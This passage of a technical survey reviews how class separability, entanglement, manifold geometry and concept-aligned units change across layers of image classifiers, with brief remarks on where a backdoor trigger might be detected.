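with both accuracies taken from probes on a dataset the network had not learned. If such a probe reaches 80% at the best layer and 60% at the penultimate one, r is 75. They called a tunnel strong if r was below 80, medium from 80 to 90, weak from 90 to 95, and negligible above that. By this standard, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. These numbers don't show how common tunnels are in practice, because Harun and colleagues varied the training conditions on purpose, and half of their measurements came from networks trained without data augmentation.

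Augmentation, which here meant random cropping and flipping of the training images, had a sizeable effect, as did two features of the architecture:

| Comparison | Average r |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation / with it | 64.3 / 78.4 |
| 17-layer VGG / 11-layer VGG | 69.4 / 89.2 |
| VGG with pooling in all five stages / without it in the first two | 64.9 / 84.4 |

The tunnel also shrank considerably when Harun and colleagues spread 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10. Adding images without adding classes had a much smaller effect. Higher resolution also helped, though its effect on r was small. The number of parameters per training image played a minor part in this larger comparison, although Masarczyk and colleagues had suspected that tunnels form mainly because a network has far more parameters than its task needs.

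Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Two were ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, and both had weak tunnels. Most of the others had no tunnel, including the newer convolutional networks called ConvNeXt. Alain and Bengio's figures also show no tunnel, which is compatible with the ResNet-50 result because probes for learned classes can keep improving while probes for other classes decline.

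The two groups disagree about how specialised the late layers are. In VGG-19, Masarczyk and colleagues could exchange the tunnels from the two stages of training without losing accuracy on the corresponding task (92.0% before and 92.5% after for one set of five classes). When Harun and colleagues repeated the exchange in a ResNet-18 with two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the earlier set dropped from 64.0% to 37.6%. Retraining also recovered more of the forgotten task with the tunnel (51.4%) than without it (45.6%). The experiments differ in architecture, images and number of classes, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. But these results show that a layer can count as part of a tunnel by the 95% rule and still affect accuracy.

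Harun and colleagues proposed that the extractor grows in proportion to the diversity of the training images until it takes up the whole network. Their experiments provide stronger evidence that the extractor grows with diversity than that the growth is proportional.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists the tunnel effect among the explanations for why middle layers often transfer better than the last, although it studies transformers, not convolutional networks. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divided a VGG-19 into five parts and found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 typically peaked one or two parts before the end. It used nonlinear kernel methods instead of linear probes, so the result is more about the information a layer makes available than about its linear separability.

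### Colour, shape and texture

An unfamiliar set of classes mixes many properties together. To separate them, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew images covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify one property while the other two varied independently of it, then fitted linear probes for all three. They used seven values of each property, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

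The probes covered the upper part of ResNet-50 and of AlexNet, an older design that ends in three fully connected layers. Even before the networks were trained, probes could decode colour, shape and texture well above chance. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture, and a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training a network to classify one property raised probe accuracy for that property, unless accuracy was already at its ceiling. Accuracy for the other two properties fell below the untrained level but stayed above chance.

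In AlexNet, the properties that the task did not need also became harder to decode from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected ones. Untrained networks showed the same decline, so learning cannot be the whole explanation. The fully connected layers were also much narrower. Hermann and Lampinen had cut them to 29 units each to match the smaller number of classes, and they left the effect of that width for later work. Their comparison of trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that training suppresses unneeded properties.

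Training can make a property harder to decode even when that property predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label. Colour could then be decoded almost perfectly from the network's activations, while shape became harder to decode than before training at both the last pooling layer and the first fully connected layer. When shape and texture each predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured property had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

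Networks trained on natural photographs also retain properties that have little influence on their decisions. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ImageNet classifiers tend to label such images by texture. Yet linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. In ResNet-50, probes just before global average pooling identified the texture 80.9% of the time, but still identified the shape 66.2% of the time.

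Shape accuracy then dropped through AlexNet's fully connected layers and across ResNet-50's global average pooling. Pooling discards most of the information about where each unit responded, so the drop there suggests that part of the shape information was in the spatial layout of the responses.

These probes measure shape only as a label for the whole image. *Shape or Texture* (2021) points out that such a label cannot show how well a layer encodes an object's shape pixel by pixel. A network might retain enough information to tell a cat's outline from a car's without retaining the outline itself. None of these experiments tested position or pose. The earlier finding that trained networks keep some information about pose in their final layers suggests that information outside the label may not all fade in the same way.

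### What theory can guarantee

A proof in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the trend for learned classes, but only at the end of the network. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose output weights are the best possible for that layer after a training update. In such a network, the update increases training accuracy if and only if it makes the hidden layer more linearly separable. Training therefore has to improve the layer that feeds the final classifier. The theorem doesn't cover how separability should change from one hidden layer to the next.

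Wei and colleagues (2026) studied that step. Their measure, described earlier, counts the samples of other classes that unavoidably remain on the target class's side of a flat boundary. If m is that count and |A| the number of samples in the target class, the score is

s = 1 − m/|A|

and a score of 1 means complete separation.

The traffic signs show how a layer can raise this score. As before, u₁ is 1 for red and u₂ is 1 for round, and the target class contains the red square and blue round signs. A boundary that keeps both of them on one side can exclude either the red round sign or the blue square one, but not both. So m = 1 and s = 0.5. Let the next layer have three units:

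a₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), a₂ = ReLU(u₁ − u₂), a₃ = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

| Sign | In the target class? | (a₁, a₂, a₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Red, square | Yes | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue, round | Yes | (0, 0, 1) |
| Red, round | No | (1, 0, 0) |
| Blue, square | No | (0, 0, 0) |

The boundary a₂ + a₃ = 0.5 now separates the classes, and s = 1. The two-unit version of this layer merged two of the four signs, but here all four still have different activations, so a layer can make classes separable without discarding information.

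Wei and colleagues proved that this construction works more generally. The units a₂ and a₃ receive the same quantity with opposite signs, so their inputs to the ReLU sum to zero, but their outputs sum to the quantity's absolute value. If this value is large for every target sample and small for some intruding samples, a boundary can now exclude those intruders. Another unit, a₁ in the example, keeps out the samples that the old boundary already excluded. If the layer removes r intruders, s rises by at least r/|A|, which is 1/2 in the example.

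This guarantee shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also covers only a single layer, and Wei and colleagues leave chains of layers and residual shortcuts to future work. The weighted sums must never map two different points to the same output, which requires at least as many outputs as inputs. Convolutional networks often break this condition. In ResNet-50, the number of activations halves from the second stage to the third, and again from the third to the fourth.

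Their experiment on a trained network used a vision transformer and the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They searched for boundaries that completely separated one class's training images from all the others. Before training, they found boundaries for about 65 classes after the activation function in the first block, and for 101 to 111 classes from the third block on. After 20 passes through the training data, they found them for 177 classes in every block. By this measure, separability increased with depth in random layers, as it did on MNIST, but did not increase after the first activation function in the trained network. The search can miss boundaries and did not test new images, so probe accuracy on held-out images could still have improved in later blocks.

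### Which labels, and which networks

The near-monotonic improvement with depth is an empirical regularity for one kind of label, the classes that a network learned. It held in a small digit classifier, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and probe width cannot explain most of it in ResNet-50. In deep networks trained on small images, probe accuracy rises and then flattens, sometimes less than halfway through the network. For classes that such networks never learned, the best layer often comes before the end, but the decline after it weakens or disappears with more varied training data. For individual properties such as shape, the evidence is mainly from the upper layers, where properties the network does not need tend to fade but remain decodable.

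A backdoored network has to detect the attacker's trigger to give the attacker's answer, so some layer should encode it. Once the network has moved its representation of a poisoned stop sign towards "speed limit", the difference between that image and a real speed-limit sign no longer matters for the output. If late layers compress this difference as they compress others that the labels do not require, a trigger should be easiest to find before the last layers, and the penultimate layer would be a poor default place for a defender to look. The experiments on depth make this prediction plausible, but none of them involved a backdoor.

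## Distances and geometry between classes at each layer

Distances between activations are more informative than a linear probe about whether late layers squeeze each class together and erase differences within it. A probe reveals little about this because it does not measure how far apart the classes lie. Researchers use these distances to measure class entanglement, which is how close inputs of different classes lie in a layer relative to inputs of the same class. By some of these measures, classes remain thoroughly mixed even in layers that classify well.

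### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured entanglement with a formula from 2007, to which they added an adjustable temperature. Take a batch of images and, for each one, draw another image from the batch at random, with nearby images much more likely to come up than distant ones. The probability that the drawn image has the same label as image i is

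q(i) = Σⱼ exp(−d(i, j)²/T) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)²/T)

where d is the distance between two images' activations, j runs over the other images of i's class, and k runs over all the other images in the batch. The temperature T controls how quickly the probability falls off with distance. The loss is the average of −log q(i) over the batch, so it is close to zero when every image has its own class around it.

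If T = 1 and a layer has a single unit, its activations might be 0 and 1 for one class and 3 and 4 for the other. From the point at 1, the squared distances to 0, 3 and 4 are 1, 4 and 9, which give weights of 0.368, 0.018 and 0.0001. Only the point at 0 is in the same class, so q = 0.368/0.386 = 0.95 and −log q = 0.049. The point at 0 is further from the other class, so its −log q is only 0.0003. By symmetry, the points at 3 and 4 have the same two values, and the loss, which is the average over all four points, is 0.025. If the classes are {0, 3} and {1, 4} instead, the loss is 8.02, because each point is three units from the other point in its class and one unit from a point in the other class.

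Multiplying every activation by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature T by 100, so at a fixed temperature two layers can have different losses just because one outputs larger numbers. Frosst and colleagues therefore search for the temperature that gives the lowest loss. For the classes {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the loss approaches zero as T shrinks. For the mixed classes, no temperature brings the loss below ln 3, or 1.10, which is the loss from picking one of the other three points at random. With ten equally common classes, picking at random gives a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30.

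### Entanglement that rises during training

Frosst and colleagues found that entanglement in the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply at the start of training. It then rose again in every layer except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. They suggest that the other layers were discovering features that several classes share. When they averaged entanglement over each block, it stayed level or rose in the first three blocks and fell in the last, so the output layer's fall presumably outweighed the rise in the layers just before it.

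The pattern depends on the data. In a small network trained on MNIST, the loss fell at every layer during training, most likely because the digits are already fairly easy to separate as pixels. Entanglement did not decline steadily with depth in a trained MNIST network. The loss was 1.39 after the first convolutional layer, 0.75 after the second, 1.75 at a fully connected layer and 0.13 at the output scores. These values come from a fixed temperature of 100, so differences in activation size may explain part of the unevenness.

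If entangled hidden layers are a by-product of good features, encouraging entanglement might improve a classifier. Frosst and colleagues tested this by training networks to minimise

cross-entropy + α × (sum of the soft nearest neighbour losses in the hidden layers)

with a negative α, which rewards entanglement. On CIFAR-10, the best run reached a test accuracy of 91.22%, against 90.78% for the best run without the reward. The averages over 100 runs were closer, at 89.90% and 89.71%, and they are the better guide, since the best of 100 runs depends partly on luck. An automatic search that could choose either sign for α settled on large negative values. The gain was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where the average rose from 90.25% to 91.06%, though over only four runs. All of these networks trained without other regularisers (techniques that limit overfitting),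 and it is possible that some of the benefit would disappear alongside them.

In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) also connect excessive class separation with overfitting. They argue that the invariant features a network needs for new images involve some entanglement.

### Separable classes that are not far apart

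High entanglement and perfect probe accuracy can coexist at the same layer and the same point in training, so rising entanglement need not contradict the finding that probes for learned classes almost always improve with depth. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the probe results compare the layers of one trained network, whereas the entanglement curves track each layer through training.

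Two classes can be linearly separable and still have a high soft nearest neighbour loss. For example, suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the other has points at (0, 1) and (10, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them perfectly, but each point's nearest neighbour, one unit away, belongs to the other class, while the only other point in its own class is ten units away. The loss is about 99 at T = 1, and at any temperature it is at least 1.10, the value for picking one of the other three points at random.

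A probe can give the horizontal coordinate a weight of zero, but a distance always includes it. In a real layer, that coordinate might encode pose or background. If a layer starts to encode pose more strongly, the classes will become more entangled, even though a flat boundary between them can stay in the same place. This fits Frosst and colleagues' explanation of their results, that images form clusters that have little to do with class but help the network classify them later.

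The loss can also be low when a linear probe fails. In the earlier example, a linear probe fails because no straight line can separate red round and blue square signs from red square and blue round ones. If the layer received many slightly different photographs of each sign, they would form four tight clusters, one at each corner of a square. Every photograph's nearest neighbours would then belong to its own class, so the loss would be almost zero. Frosst and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that if a class starts in two separate clusters, minimising the loss leaves it that way.

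Distances can also show that an image's nearest neighbours mostly belong to a different class from the one the network predicts. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make an ordinary network misclassify them. At each layer, they found an altered image's nearest neighbours among images from its true class and the wrongly predicted class, and counted how many belonged to each. In the first layers, most neighbours came from the true class, and for two of the four kinds of attack this was often still the case near the last hidden layer. With a third kind, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount, the altered image was eventually surrounded by images from the wrong class.

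A backdoored network could behave differently because it was trained to give poisoned images the target label, whereas an ordinary network was never trained to misclassify adversarial examples. The comparison still suggests that an image's final label is a poor predictor of its neighbours at earlier layers.

### A ratio that shrinks by a constant factor

Another way to measure separation is to compare how much images vary within their classes with how much the class averages vary. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, computed two matrices from a layer's activations:

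S_w = average of (x − m_c)(x − m_c)ᵀ

S_b = average of (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

Here x is one image's list of activations, m_c is the mean for its class, m is the mean of all images, and both averages run over all images. The ratio is then

D = trace(S_w S_b⁺)

where S_b⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions in which the class means do not differ. With a single unit, D is simply the variance within classes divided by the variance between their means. For the classes {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the means are 0.5 and 3.5, each point is 0.5 from its class mean, and each mean is 1.5 from the overall mean. So D = 0.25/2.25 = 0.11.

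| One class | Other class | Can a flat boundary separate them? | Soft nearest neighbour loss at T = 1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | Yes | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 4 | No | 8.02 | 9 |
| (0, 0) and (10, 0) | (0, 1) and (10, 1) | Yes | 99 | 0 |

On the parallel lines, D agrees with the probe and disagrees completely with the nearest neighbour loss. Each class varies only horizontally and the class means differ only vertically, so the variation within classes does not affect D.

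He and Su found that D shrinks by roughly the same factor at every layer. If D₀ is its value for the raw images and Dₗ its value after l layers, then

Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀

for some ρ between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of D falls along a straight line. In fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST with three different optimisers, the correlation between log D and depth was between −0.997 and −1.000. One of the 20-layer networks had ρ = 0.818, which halves D every 3.45 layers. Over the 19 layers before the output, that leaves about 2% of the original value.

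The same pattern appeared in AlexNet and a 13-layer VGG, and in residual networks when He and Su measured D once per block, though it was slightly clearer in the fully connected networks. The pattern develops slowly during training. Before training, D may grow with depth. The early layers reduce D fastest at first, and the later layers catch up. In one 20-layer network, the straight line began to emerge only after 100 passes through the training data.

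D can fall steadily through a network even when probe accuracy levels off partway, as it does in the tunnels described earlier. If the class at 3 and 4 moves to 6 and 7, D falls from 0.11 to 0.03, but a probe cannot improve because a threshold already separated the classes perfectly. He and Su also computed D on the training set, not on the images used to measure probe accuracy, and a low D on training images does not guarantee that new images will separate equally well.

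### When layers do not share the work equally

In *How deep is deep enough?* (2019), Schilling, Metzner and colleagues found a less regular pattern on test images. Their score rescales each unit's activations to a common range, then subtracts the average distance between classes from the average distance within classes. It is 0 when labels are random and −1 when classes separate perfectly. In fully connected networks, the score improved from the first layer on MNIST, but stayed flat or got worse for the first two layers on Fashion-MNIST and the first five on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, rapid improvement lasted about five layers, then slowed or stopped.

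They also found that networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers followed the same curve on CIFAR-10, so a given layer separated the classes about equally well regardless of the network's total depth. This is hard to reconcile with He and Su, whose ρ changes with depth. Differences in the measures, the length of training, and the use of training or test images may explain some of the disagreement. CIFAR-10 is also difficult for fully connected networks. The score had reached only about −0.1 by the end of the rapid phase, so the curve describes networks that never separated the classes well.

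Schilling and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs from Caltech-101, a dataset with different classes. None of the network's 175 layers, counting every small operation as a layer, showed the rapid phase. Probes on unfamiliar classes can do well at some depth, so the information was probably present, but the network had not gathered the new classes into compact groups.

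*Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) relates how much each layer separates the classes to the network's nonlinearity and the noise in its training. According to the theory, the shallow layers may contribute more, the deep layers may contribute more, or all may contribute equally. The noise can come from the data, the learning rate, the batch size, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The theory models the network as a chain of blocks joined by springs, where each spring's extension represents the separation at one layer. If two neighbouring springs have different lengths, they exert a net pull on the block between them.

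Mathematical derivations of equal progress so far cover much simpler networks. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed networks without ReLUs whose training inputs are all at right angles to one another. They showed that training changes only a small part of each weight matrix, and used this to describe how the classes separate and become more compact from layer to layer. But a network without ReLUs cannot make inseparable classes separable, so a falling D means only that the classes become more compact relative to the distances between them.

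### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network has fitted its training images, the penultimate layer tends towards a state called neural collapse. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out symmetrically. The within-class spread S_w and D both go to zero. With K classes, the means vary in at most K − 1 directions, which is close to the number of directions that remained in the tunnels of some networks. He and Su found that the geometric decay of D appears earlier in training than collapse, so classes can tighten steadily from layer to layer in a network that has not collapsed.

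If collapse were complete, a defender could not use the penultimate layer to tell poisoned stop signs in the training data from real speed-limit signs, because both would map to the same point. Real networks only approach complete collapse, and the remaining spread within a class can still reflect differences between the images.

### Capacity, dimension and radius

These measures all reduce a layer to one number without explaining what about the classes has changed, but manifold capacity comes with an explanation of the change. A manifold is the cloud of activations that a layer produces for all images of one class. Capacity is defined by randomly assigning each class, with all its images, to one of two groups and checking whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. With P classes and N units, the boundary almost always exists when P/N is below a critical value, called the capacity,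 and almost never exists above it. The review *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes capacity as the largest number of objects that a hyperplane can separate with high probability.

To measure capacity, an analyst can project the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until only half of the random groupings of classes are separable. If that happens at 500 dimensions for 100 classes, the capacity is 100/500 = 0.2.

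The limits follow from Cover's result that half of all labellings are separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions. The capacity is therefore at most 2, which is reached when each class has shrunk to one point. If each class consists of M images with nothing in common, it counts as M separate points, and the capacity is 2/M. With 50 images per class, a layer of 1,000 units could separate between 40 and 2,000 classes.

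Capacity is a count per unit, which helps account for a probe having more weights in wide layers. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) found in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* that capacity changed little with the number of units or classes once both were large enough, so an analyst can estimate it from a sample of a layer's units.

The radius, dimension and centre correlation of the manifolds largely determine capacity. The boundary that separates two groups of classes with the widest margin depends on at most one point from each manifold, called an anchor point. When the grouping changes, the anchor point moves to a different part of the manifold. The radius measures how far the anchor points spread, relative to the typical distance between class centres, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread in. Centre correlation measures how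 similar the directions of different class centres are. Correlated centres lower the capacity, as though the classes had moved closer together.

An approximation that Chou and colleagues give shows how the first two combine:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D_M

where R is the radius and D_M the dimension. Smaller, flatter manifolds therefore leave room for more classes.

### What happens to the manifolds across layers

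Cohen and colleagues tracked these properties through the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, using groups of 50 classes. At the pixel level, the classes were almost indistinguishable from random collections of images. Capacity rose to about ten times the random level by the last layers, where most of the increase occurred in both networks. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement, which is stronger evidence that training matters than the digit probes provided.

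In AlexNet, for images that the network scored highly for their class, the dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 at the end, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the approximate formula, capacity grows nearly sevenfold, from 0.019 to 0.128. The fall in dimension alone accounts for a factor of 4 and the fall in radius for a factor of 1.7. Using a more careful method, Cohen and colleagues also found that the fall in dimension contributed more. They replaced each manifold with a ball of the same dimension but kept its radius at the pixel-layer value. The balls had 90% of the manifolds' actual capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Shrinking the radius with the dimension fixed gave little improvement in capacity.

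The radius fell fairly evenly across the layers, but the dimension rose in the middle layers before it dropped. A ReLU usually reduces the radius and the centre correlation but raises the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small block, reduces the radius and dimension but usually raises the correlation. Sequences of these operations consistently made the classes more separable only when the weights were trained.

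Cohen and colleagues also built manifolds from single photographs by shifting or shearing them. The first convolutional layer greatly reduced the dimension of the shifted manifolds, and for the strongest distortions the capacity grew almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. Networks therefore handle much of a change in position in the first layer, but need many layers to handle the variation within a class such as "dog".

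More recently, Chou and colleagues tracked the last layer of a VGG-11 as it learned CIFAR-10. Training and test accuracy levelled off quickly, but the geometry of the manifolds continued to change substantially, in four stages. The manifolds first contracted, then became more aligned with one another, then became less aligned as the classes moved apart. In the last stage, the correlation between their centres declined further.

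Chou and colleagues also varied how fast the intermediate layers learned relative to the final classifier. Faster feature learning at first made probes more accurate on CIFAR-100 classes, which the network had never seen. Beyond a certain point, accuracy on these classes dropped sharply, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving. The probe results were similar in VGG-11 and ResNet-18, but the reason for the drop differed. The manifolds of the CIFAR-100 classes grew in radius in VGG-11 and in dimension in ResNet-18.

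### Labels the network has to memorise

Separation depends on the choice of labels, and training labels can be wrong. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave some of the training images random labels (half of the images in one set of runs) and trained networks until they had memorised nearly all of those labels. They then measured the capacity of the mislabelled images twice, once grouped by random label and once by true class.

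When a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 reached its peak test accuracy, well before the end of training, it had not yet memorised the random labels given to some training images. These images had a capacity close to 0.04 when grouped by their random labels, the lowest possible value for 50 images per class. They closely resembled test images when grouped by their true classes, and became more separable with depth. The network classified many of them correctly, although their training labels were wrong.

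By the end of training, the late layers had changed abruptly. They now separated the images well by their random labels, but the true classes, which the earlier layers had untangled, were tangled again. The geometry of the early layers had barely changed. Stephenson and colleagues then restored the weights of only the last convolutional layer to their values from earlier in training. The network recovered more than 90% of its best test accuracy, even though its three fully connected layers kept their final weights.

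They attribute late memorisation to the gradients at the start of training. A weight changes in a consistent direction only if many images with the same label activate a unit in a similar way. Images with the same random label have nothing in common, so their contributions to the gradient largely cancel, while those of correctly labelled images add up. Small gradients in the early layers could not explain the pattern, because the gradients there became small only well after the network had memorised the labels.

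Poisoned images, like these mislabelled ones, have labels that contradict what they depict. If an analyst computes D or capacity on the poisoned training set, a low D or a high capacity in a late layer could partly reflect the attacker's labels. But poisoned images share a trigger, so their contributions to the gradient should add up rather than cancel. A network may therefore learn a trigger earlier in training than it memorises random labels, and possibly in earlier layers.

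## Units that match human concepts at each layer

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) tests each unit directly against labelled images to see whether it matches a human concept. Linear probes and distances cannot show this because they do not depend on how a layer's axes are oriented. Network Dissection produced some of the best-known results on what different layers detect, and researchers have used such results to justify their choice of layer for a backdoor detector to inspect.

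### Scoring one unit

The method needs images whose contents are already labelled. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures. Most labels mark regions pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

For each unit, the analyst records the activation at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. The analyst then enlarges the unit's channel to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If M is this mask and L the region labelled with some concept, the score is the intersection over union:

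IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Both sums run over all images that have labels in the concept's category. A unit counts as a detector if its highest score exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with that score. Bau and colleagues count the different concepts among a layer's labels and call this the number of unique detectors.

Suppose the whole dataset had 1,000 pixels, with a unit's mask covering 5 of them and lamps covering 10. If 3 pixels of the mask lie on lamps, the score is 3/(5 + 10 − 3) = 0.25. If only one does, the score is 1/14 = 0.07, which is still enough to count the unit as a lamp detector, although four fifths of its strongest responses are elsewhere. The threshold is lenient, but a randomly placed mask would rarely reach it in a large dataset. In this example, such a mask would share 0.05 pixels with the lamps on average, for a score of about 0.003.

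If black covers 200 of the 1,000 pixels, the score is at most 5/200 = 0.025, even when the whole mask lies on black, so no unit can count as a detector of black. The eleven colours cover every pixel, so each covers 9% on average, and a colour of average frequency has a maximum score of 0.055. The rules therefore make common colours hard or impossible to detect.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, saw a related effect when they loosened the threshold. More units received labels for colours and textures, and one unit's label changed from paintings to brown while another's changed from horses to brown. The researchers chose the strict threshold to bring out specific concepts, but this choice also affects comparisons between layers that respond to colours and layers that respond to objects.

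### From colours to objects in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues applied the method to all five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) of two AlexNet networks, one trained to classify scenes and the other trained on ImageNet. Colour and texture detectors dominated conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors emerged in conv5. The network trained on scenes had more detectors for high-level concepts, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

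Bau and colleagues checked their method's labels by showing people the fifteen image patches that activated a unit most strongly and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. Raters accepted 37% of the method's labels at conv1 and 71% at conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of phrases written by other people. The gap was much larger at conv1, where Bau and colleagues found that the colours and textures in the Broden dataset could adequately describe only a minority of the units.

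The descriptions that people wrote are a useful check on the depth trend, because they were not limited to Broden's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues sorted them by type. As shares of all units in each layer of the scene network, their counts come to:

| Layer | Units | Described by people (%) | As a colour or texture (%) | As a part or object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 59 | 57 | 2 |
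| conv2 | 256 | 49 | 38 | 9 |
| conv3 | 384 | 64 | 28 | 32 |
| conv4 | 384 | 67 | 24 | 38 |
| conv5 | 256 | 76 | 14 | 51 |

With depth, the units in this network show a large, steady shift from matching colours and textures to matching parts and objects. The share of units that people could describe rises much less, and it falls at conv2.

### Rotating conv5

In the networks tested, single units matched more human concepts than random combinations of units did. Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in the scene network, which left 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors dropped in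 both.

The rotation does not change the layer's discriminative power, and Zhou and colleagues checked that a network could also learn from the rotated activations. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and reset and retrained its fully connected layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

Probe accuracy and concept alignment are therefore not interchangeable measures for comparing layers. Ordinary training can also change one with little effect on the other. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes.

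### How the vocabulary affects the count

Counting the distinct concepts that each layer's units detect favours deep layers, because Broden has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts, but for only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A layer whose units respond only to colours and textures can have at most 58 unique detectors, however well each unit matches its concept. People identified 36 colour units in conv1, which could add at most 11 to the count, and 114 object units in conv5, which could add up to 114.

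Width adds to this advantage. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) notes that convolutional networks typically have more units in later layers. AlexNet, for example, has 96 units in conv1 and 256 in conv5. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with global average pooling and tripled the width of conv5, the network had many more unique detectors and nearly the same accuracy. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, made no significant difference.

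Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the method misses concepts absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room, and concepts more specific than its labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool. However, neither the vocabulary nor the width of the layers can explain the shift in the human descriptions, which is measured as a share of units. The change from colours to objects in AlexNet looks real, but the size of the increase in unique detectors does not reliably measure it.

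*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) scores units without a vocabulary of concepts. It uses an image-similarity model to test whether the images that strongly activate a unit resemble one another more than they resemble weakly activating ones. The scores correlated at 0.80 with human judgements of individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in those judgements allows. Across more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, both a layer's position and its width affected the score, so comparisons between layers have to account for width.

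Zimmermann and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a linear classifier using a network's last convolutional layer did better on new datasets when that layer had more object detectors. But their networks formed two clusters. Those trained on labels had more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without labels, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between the two groups.

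### A comparison at equal width

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared layers of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. It raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1% and used a segmentation model instead of human labels to mark the concepts. Conv5_1 and conv5_3 are two layers apart at the end of the network's convolutional part. Each has 512 units on a 14 by 14 grid, so differences in width cannot explain the results.

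| | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts the model can mark | 335 | 1,452 | 25 | 11 |
| Concepts matched in conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Concepts matched in conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of matched objects nearly doubled over two layers, while the number of matched parts peaked at conv5_1. More objects than parts were matched in conv5_3, even though the vocabulary had over four times as many parts. It had so many largely because it counted the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as parts. However, the comparison covers only the end of the network, and the segmentation model averaged just 23.4% IoU on objects.

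The same method found the most object and part units at the fifth of fifteen layers in an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Deeper layers therefore do not always contain more object detectors, and it may matter whether a network produces an image or takes one as input.

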